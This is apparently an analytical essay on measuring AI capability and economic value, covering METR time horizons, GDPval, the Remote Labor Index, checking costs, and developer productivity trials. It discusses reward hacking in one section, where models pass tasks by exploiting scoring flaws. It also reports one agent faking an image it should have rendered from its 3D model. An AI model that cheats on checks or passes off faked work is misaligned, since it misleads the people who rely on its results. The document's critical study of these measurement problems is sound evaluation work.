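METR's test of the different curves gives some support for this expectation. METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curves to the rest, and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. The version in which all models share one slope predicted them best. With a shared slope, the 80% and 99% horizons are each a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so all three double at the same rate. However, the test used the existing tasks, which contain little information about 99% reliability. Similar growth rates also don't help a buyer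 today, because the 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon if Opus 4.5 is typical.

### A few tasks, timed by a few people

The horizons of the best models depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* observed in 2025 that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. It suggested that a developer could get a longer horizon by training on similar problems.

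METR's check on its public tasks supports the first point, because it shows that a few tasks can change a model's horizon by hours. About 15% of the suite is public. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning problems. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these problems and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of problem.

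Researchers estimated most of the human times for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only 5 of them have times measured from people doing the task. Using tasks that were timed more than once, METR calculates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is four.

Errors of this size don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too long by chance, just as the winner of a single race probably had a good day. Using one method, METR estimated that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR instead treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

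Another of METR's choices lowers the horizons instead. When it estimates how long a task takes people, it ignores those who fail, as ARC Prize does when it sets the baseline for each level of its games. Suppose that two people finish a task in three hours and two more give up after six. METR records three hours, although a typical person would evidently need longer. METR explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

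The professionals METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers and thinks it is hard to draw substantive conclusions from the benchmark. METR's author concedes that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, and says that consistency mattered most.

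A consistent error in task times affects the trend less than it affects any single horizon. If top engineers needed half the time for every task, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The horizon also doubled roughly 14 times between GPT-2 in 2019, at about one second, and Opus 4.5, at almost five hours, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is wrong by only one doubling in 14. This fits ErnestScribbler's results, in which a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

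An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. If METR's researchers overestimate the length of long tasks in particular, the newest models look too good compared with the older ones. This matters a lot over a short period. For example, seven doublings in two years mean one every 104 days, but if the last horizon is twice what it should be, there were only six, or one every 122 days. METR's author passes on a colleague's warning that the apparent acceleration in 2025 could partly be an error of this kind. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test it. The seven-month doubling time since 2019 is therefore more reliable than the three-month doubling time since 2024.

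### Tidy tasks and people new to the job

The tasks have to be clear enough for a program to mark them, which most work is not. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real ones. Automatic marking leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake has severe consequences in very few.

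METR doesn't dispute that this overstates the models' abilities. Its original study found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and in a later study their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Agents inside an AI company face messier work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

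One reason to expect the gap to persist is that developers can train models on any task that a program can mark. They do this by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. METR's author concludes that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, an evaluator would need to build more realistic exercises than the laboratories do, which is hard.

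The people METR timed were also new to each task. They had the same instructions and tools as the AI and no history with the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced team member might need far less time. Naam cites an estimate that the difference can be as much as tenfold.

Comparing the AI with newcomers is a fair test of ability, because the AI doesn't know the project either. But a manager choosing between an AI and a colleague who knows the code for a job has to convert the horizon into the colleague's time. If the colleague works five times as fast as a newcomer, a five-hour horizon corresponds to one hour for the colleague.

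### When a model cheats

A model sometimes passes a task without doing what the task's designer intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. This is called *reward hacking*. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR also changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on.

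The decision can matter more than any refinement of the statistics. Imagine that a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 45, cheats in 15 and fails in 40. If the curve has the same slope as that of Opus 4.5, the horizon depends on the treatment of the 15 as follows:

| Cheating attempts count as | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60% | 20 hours |
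| Nothing (left out) | 53% | About 12 hours |
| Failures | 45% | About 7 hours |

Someone who wants the work done should count attempts in which the model cheated as failures, because the work wasn't done. Leaving them out assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded as often on those attempts as on the others. That might be a reasonable guess about its ability, but models may well cheat more often on tasks they can't do honestly. Counting cheating as success is defensible only if the designer's rules were so unclear that the shortcut was a legitimate answer. A published time horizon for a model that cheats often is hard to interpret without the cheating rate and the scoring rule.

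### Tasks that need judgement

METR published its next major set of results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and the rest of the title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. (Newsroom America gives the doubling time of the original chart as four months. METR's figure was seven, and about four is its later estimate for models released since 2023.)

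The longer tasks address the old suite's most pressing fault, which was that its tasks were no longer long enough to measure the best models. They do less to reduce the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and the longer a task is, the more it costs to time several people doing it.

METR also tested models on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

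These results fit the explanation from reinforcement learning. A program can check whether code runs, so a model can practise on millions of coding problems. The value of a new evaluation may become clear only after researchers have used it for months, so practice at designing them is slow and expensive. If that explanation is correct, time horizons on checkable tasks can keep doubling without models improving equally at choosing what to work on.

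The evidence is still thin. Designing an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use is hard for people too, so a fair comparison would include designs by human researchers and hide from the graders who wrote each one. Without a human score, the result shows that the models fell short of a professional standard, but not how far they trail the people who try to meet it. Philosophical arguments are also difficult to grade, because the grades depend on whose judgement counts as correct.

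Judgement also doesn't fit easily into the time-horizon method. Fitting the curve requires a pass or a fail for every attempt and a number of hours for every task. A researcher may think of a good question in a minute or not at all, and two weeks of work can produce an evaluation that is useful, useless or somewhere in between. For such work, having people compare the quality of human and machine work is more informative than measuring how long a task the machine can finish.

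## How can machine and human work be compared in quality and cost?

Judges can compare two pieces of work without knowing how long either took. OpenAI used this method for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test named after gross domestic product (GDP). It covers 44 occupations, whose workers earn a total of $3 trillion a year, from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, OpenAI chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. An occupation counted as digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight for important and frequent tasks.

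Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one example from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

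### Blind comparison

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work from people and models. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model made three attempts at each task and three experts graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

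The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. A competitor's model leading on OpenAI's own test is some reassurance about bias. By February 2026 the best score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). In April, OpenAI reported 84.9% for its GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Two equally good workers would each score above 50% if some comparisons ended in a tie, because the score counts ties as well as wins. With 14% ties, each would win 43% of comparisons and score 57%. GPT-5.5 scores far above the level that indicates equal quality, unless ties have become very common.

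The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing products are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to review GPT-5 products that had lost their comparisons. The experts rated about 29% of these as unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the human product, and in 23% of ratings the expert preferred the model's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its products were unfit for use. Its success rate is therefore about 82% for an employer who needs only acceptable work, and 39% for one who needs work as good as an expert's.

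### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI built this test mostly from work that freelancers had sold to clients through Upwork, an online marketplace. Its 240 projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and half cost $200 or less. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, took 60 hours.

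Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and decide whether the AI's meets the client's brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects for which the majority says yes. In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the set's $143,991, so Manus automated 1.2% of the work by value.

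The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest as of July 2026. (The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5.) With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for the 15.8% figure is about 11% to 20%.

Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

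### Near parity on one test, 6% on the other

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both scores count wins and ties against a professional's work, so the difference can't come from the scoring formula.

The kind of work probably explains most of the difference between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results. GDPval consists largely of research and writing tasks that typically produce text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index leans towards images, sound and 3D models, because evaluators must be able to inspect the results in a web browser. AI models are generally weaker at such work. Their successes on the index were mostly in audio, images, reports and code for charts.

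Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the projects, but the evidence for this is mixed. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success did not fall on projects that had taken a person longer, and if anything rose slightly. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they take only minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore concluded that time horizons don't work for this test.

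A model also has more ways to fail on a whole project. Evaluators found that 36% of the early products were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and one house looked different from one view to the next. If a project has ten parts and a model has an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, it has a 20% chance of getting all ten right.

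The quality of the judging is harder to compare. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, far less than GDPval's experts did. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

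Replacing the human judges with a model would make the evaluation less accurate for now. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human judges gave. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it should have rendered from its 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and an AI judge is bad at using 3D software for the same reason the AI worker is.

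### The cost of checking

On GDPval, an expert's time for a task costs $361 on average at typical wages. GPT-5's bill was 474 times smaller, or about 76 cents. But an expert needs 109 minutes to check the result, which costs $86, and has to do the task again if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected cost as

cost = M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's bill, R the cost of checking, w the model's win rate and H the cost of the expert's own work. For GPT-5 this is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307. The saving shrinks from a factor of 474 to a factor of 1.18.

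| Model | Win rate | Expert's cost ÷ model's bill | Expert's cost ÷ cost with checking and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but it was the only one that would have made the work more expensive than having the expert do it alone. Checking a model's output costs 24% of what the expert's own work costs, so a model has to win at least about 24% of the time to save money. Because of this checking cost, even a free model that always won would make the work only 4.2 times cheaper.

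The calculation may understate the savings because it leaves out the cost of checking human work, which many employers also check, and assumes that a rejected product has no value as a first draft. It may also overstate them because it ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes. No one has followed these steps in a real office, so the ratios are only estimates of possible savings and can't replace trials with actual workers.

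### Price per token and price per task

Developers charge for models by the token. A falling token price need not make a task cheaper, because newer models often generate much more text while they reason. The chance of success matters as well. METR (2026), in an overview of such measures, cites a formula by Erol and colleagues, who divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. Here are two invented models working on the same task:

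| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Chance of success | 25% | 80% |
| Cost per completed task, if checking is free | $0.80 | $2.50 |
| Cost per completed task, if each check costs $20 | $80.80 | $27.50 |

The newer model's price per token is half the older one's, but a completed task costs three times as much with it if a program can check the answer for free. If a person has to check it, the newer model is much cheaper, because there are fewer failed attempts to check. On a harder task, the newer model may be cheaper either way. If the older model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the newer one half the time, a completed task costs $200 with the older model and $4 with the newer one, even with free checking. All this assumes that the chance of success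 is the same on every attempt. Where a model always fails, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks, paying for more attempts won't produce a correct answer.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025), whose conclusion METR quotes, finds that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. The price of AI can therefore fall for someone who wants last year's quality while it rises for someone who always wants the best model.

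The second trend could undermine the idea that longer time horizons bring automation closer. The philosopher Toby Ord considers agents whose tasks become three times longer each year. If the cost per task also triples, the agents stay as competitive with people as before, because human wages for the task triple too. If the cost grows faster than that, the agents become less competitive, and part of the growth in their time horizons comes from spending more relative to the length of the task.

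Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models work at about 3% of human cost on tasks at their 50% time horizon, and that this share has not gone up. On these figures, computing costs aren't yet a barrier. But models fail half of their attempts at tasks of that length. If checking costs 24% of the human wage, as on GDPval, and a person redoes the failures, the total is 77% of the human cost (3% + 24% + 50%). Checking would cost less for code that comes with good automatic tests.

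### The expenditure horizon

On many problems, spending more money improves the result, at different rates for people and machines. The comparisons so far have left this out by giving each worker one price and one level of quality. In 2024, for example, agents did better than people on the RE-Bench problems in METR's task suite when budgets were small, but worse when budgets were large.

In July 2026, METR turned this pattern into a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more improvement on budgets below the horizon, and the person achieves more on budgets above it. Finding the horizon requires plotting improvement against money spent for both the agent and the person.

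In a hypothetical case, people improve a program's speed by 1% for every $2,500 spent, while the agent improves it by 0.7% for the first $500 and by another 0.2 percentage points each time its budget doubles. The agent gains more on a small budget, but people overtake it as spending grows.

| Budget | Agent's improvement | Person's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
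| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $4,000 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| $8,000 | 1.5% | 3.2% |

The curves cross at about $3,050, where the agent and people each achieve a 1.22% improvement. The agent saves nothing at that point, so a sensible manager would spend less on it. The saving is largest at about $720, which buys a 0.8% improvement that people would have charged about $2,000 for. After that, each extra dollar buys more improvement if it goes to a person.

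The manager also can't keep making progress by running the agent for $500 again and again. METR compares the agent to someone picking apples who can reach only the lower branches. The first run takes the gains within the agent's reach, which leaves little for a second run to add.

### Six agents and a speed contest

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

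For the human curve, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours of work, for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model use the code and discussions to estimate the hours behind the contributions. Its estimate was 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records were about 37% below the contributors' own. Correcting for this gives 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

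For the machine curve, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve on record 78. It then retested their solutions repeatedly, because training times vary by chance and an agent keeps whichever result looked best. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting, which puts their horizons at zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates all human work on the contest at about $250,000, so it considers these contributions modest.

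The horizons depend heavily on the human figure, which METR calls highly uncertain. It leaves out months of background thinking and the research papers behind some of the ideas. METR recalculated the two best results under other assumptions:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people need only $1,000, they overtake both agents before the agents have gained 0.2%. If people need $2,500, they overtake GPT-5.5 at a gain of about 0.9% and Opus 4.8 at about 1.3%, and the horizons are at least 14 times as large as at $1,000. Beyond those gains, the agents improve very little, and the horizons grow roughly in proportion to the human cost. The order of the two models also reverses at the lowest human cost.

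METR also counted the cost of experiments for the agents but ignored the contributors' computing costs, which were small. Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks its harness wasted money on experiments, but that fixing this would not change the horizons dramatically. However, some of the agents' gains were of little use. The contest's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". People could have delivered the acceptable speed-ups, about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, for roughly $2,250 and $1,250.

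Record 78 already contained some work by AI, which leaves less for another agent to find. METR doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on the contest. The Decoder adds that the study didn't include the newest models at the time, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, which could do considerably better. If an agent eventually beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined.

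For that case, METR's overview suggests instead dividing the human cost of reaching a given result by the agent's cost. In the invented example above, a person costs 2.8 times as much as the agent for an improvement of 0.8%, but less than half as much for one of 1.5%. The ratio is the same at every level of improvement only if one curve is a stretched version of the other along the money axis.

### Exposure and replacement

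These studies cover a few hundred tasks. To study every job, economists use *exposure* measures, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help with or that people already use it for. *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou and colleagues (2023) is an early estimate of what AI could help with. The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people already use AI for, based on how they use Anthropic's Claude models.

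An exposure score is cheap to produce because nobody has to do the tasks or judge the results. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether the AI's work is good enough or how much it costs to check. GPT-4o could produce output for every task in GDPval, but using it would have raised the cost of the work.

Suppose that AI can help an estate agent with 70% of a 40-hour week and halves the time those tasks take, including the time spent checking its work. The other tasks, such as showing people round houses, take as long as before, so the week's work now takes 26 hours. An office of ten agents could do the same business with six or seven people, or keep all ten and sell more houses, depending on how many more houses there are to sell. The exposure score is 70% in both cases.

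Measures based on use can also mislead, because people may use AI heavily for a task and still do most of it themselves, or avoid it because of company rules. Patwardhan and colleagues regard usage as a lagging indicator, since firms have often taken years or decades to reorganise around a new technology.

Even very high scores on judged work would not show that AI can take over whole jobs. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham expect a model with top marks on both to change office work as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

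## Do test results carry over to real work?

In the tests described so far, people and machines work on tasks prepared for the test. In ordinary work, people choose many of their own tasks, know the project's history, and have colleagues who may send the result back. Machines that score well may therefore be less helpful in ordinary work, or more helpful, than one would expect.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

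*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For almost all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid $150 an hour and calculated

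S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The time includes any changes that a reviewer asked for. A negative S means that AI saved time. For a task that takes two hours without AI, the forecasts and the result come to:

| Estimate | S | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1 hour 14 minutes |
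| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 2 hours 23 minutes |

After they finished, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, so surveys that ask users how much faster AI makes them are weak evidence.

In one earlier study, developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI, but models had probably seen many such servers in training. Other studies of developers in their normal jobs found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code or *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code). Becker and colleagues point out that these counts can rise when no more work gets done, because the code becomes wordier or developers split one job into several. METR avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before the coin toss.

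The trial was small, and its 95% range runs from 2% to 39% slower. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Many of those five were specific to this setting. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for an AI to add, and the projects had strict standards. Someone new to a project might have saved time with the same tools.

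### The follow-up

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

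By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of his time. If he keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the trial covers 14 hours of work that AI reduces to 13, a saving of only 7%.

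METR made the problem worse by cutting developers' pay to $50 an hour. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimate is likely a lower bound. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

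These developers turned down paid work rather than do it without AI, which is some evidence that the tools are useful. But they may have wanted to avoid tedium as much as to save time.

The obvious fixes have drawbacks. If METR set the tasks, developers couldn't withhold any, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

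### Code that passes the tests

The first trial measured the time until the work met a project's standards, whereas most programming benchmarks count a fix as correct once it passes automatic tests. To examine this difference, METR (2026) asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review fixes that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes.

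The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, failure to solve the problem. Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review fixes written by people and adjusted the agents' acceptance rates to account for this. For example, if maintainers accept 70% of good human fixes and 35% of an agent's, the agent's adjusted rate is 50%.

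A benchmark score of 60% might mean that maintainers would accept a fix for about 30% of the problems. The maintainers' acceptance rate may also be rising more slowly than the benchmark scores, according to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, though METR considers this finding weaker.

The agents had only one try, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents also all date from between mid-2024 and late 2025. The audits of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct fixes, while METR's study found tests that accept fixes the maintainers would turn down. Correcting only the tests that reject correct fixes would make the benchmark overstate agents' usefulness even more.

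### What AI companies record about their own work

AI companies can also check how often their agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI published such records for its researchers' coding agents in September 2026. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

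In November, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate without human intervention rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

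OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. If monitoring makes up 10% of delegated tasks and the rest is the kind of coding at which agents succeed 25% of the time, the overall rate is 30%. If monitoring grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 47%, although the agents are no better at either job. The overall rate can also understate improvement, because people tend to delegate harder work as they come to trust their agents. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

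"Without human intervention" is a strict standard. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the total success rate for these tasks was more than twice the rate without help. Some interventions rescue an agent that has gone wrong, but Lee notes that goals at work can change while people are pursuing them, so others may happen because the researcher has changed her mind.

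An automated judge may also score work too highly, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did on freelance projects. OpenAI's researchers report that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, meaning it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings, while OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks only. If a company has 100 hours of work, delegates 10 hours to agents, and they complete 5, their success rate is 50% but they have done only 5% of the work.

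OpenAI's September analysis also covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, which excludes much open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt to test agents on this kind of work. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

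The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their automated reviews found faults, they added caveats and carried on. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. But the agents' habit of giving up early on their most ambitious ideas would be a serious handicap in any long research project.

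### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares company records with METR's time horizons. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam concludes that the famous time-horizon charts are badly misleading about what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

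The comparison relies partly on extrapolation. Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. His ratios imply horizons of almost nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his real-work figure for OpenAI and 27 times the one for Google. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but METR hasn't measured the nine-hour and six-hour horizons.

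METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently, since METR times newcomers, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert. If newcomers take ten times as long, the gaps shrink to about 3 and 4; if they take only three times as long, gaps of 11 and 14 remain. This correction assumes that OpenAI's estimates refer to experts, but OpenAI describes them only as the time "a human" would take.

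Impossible or ambiguous requests can shorten an agent's 80% horizon by a surprising amount. METR removes tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may well ask an agent for something impossible or forget to mention a crucial detail. If 10% of requests are hopeless, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with the slope that METR found for Claude Opus 4.5, that cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.3. Naam has already raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for such requests, so they can't be counted again to explain the gap there.

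The choice of which tasks to give an agent could matter most for short tasks. A researcher who can do a clear ten-minute job faster than she can explain it will probably do it herself. The short tasks that researchers do give to agents may therefore be unusually awkward, which would lower the 80% horizon in particular.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Suppose that the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one. Logistic curves like METR's, drawn through the two success rates for each month, give these horizons:

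| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

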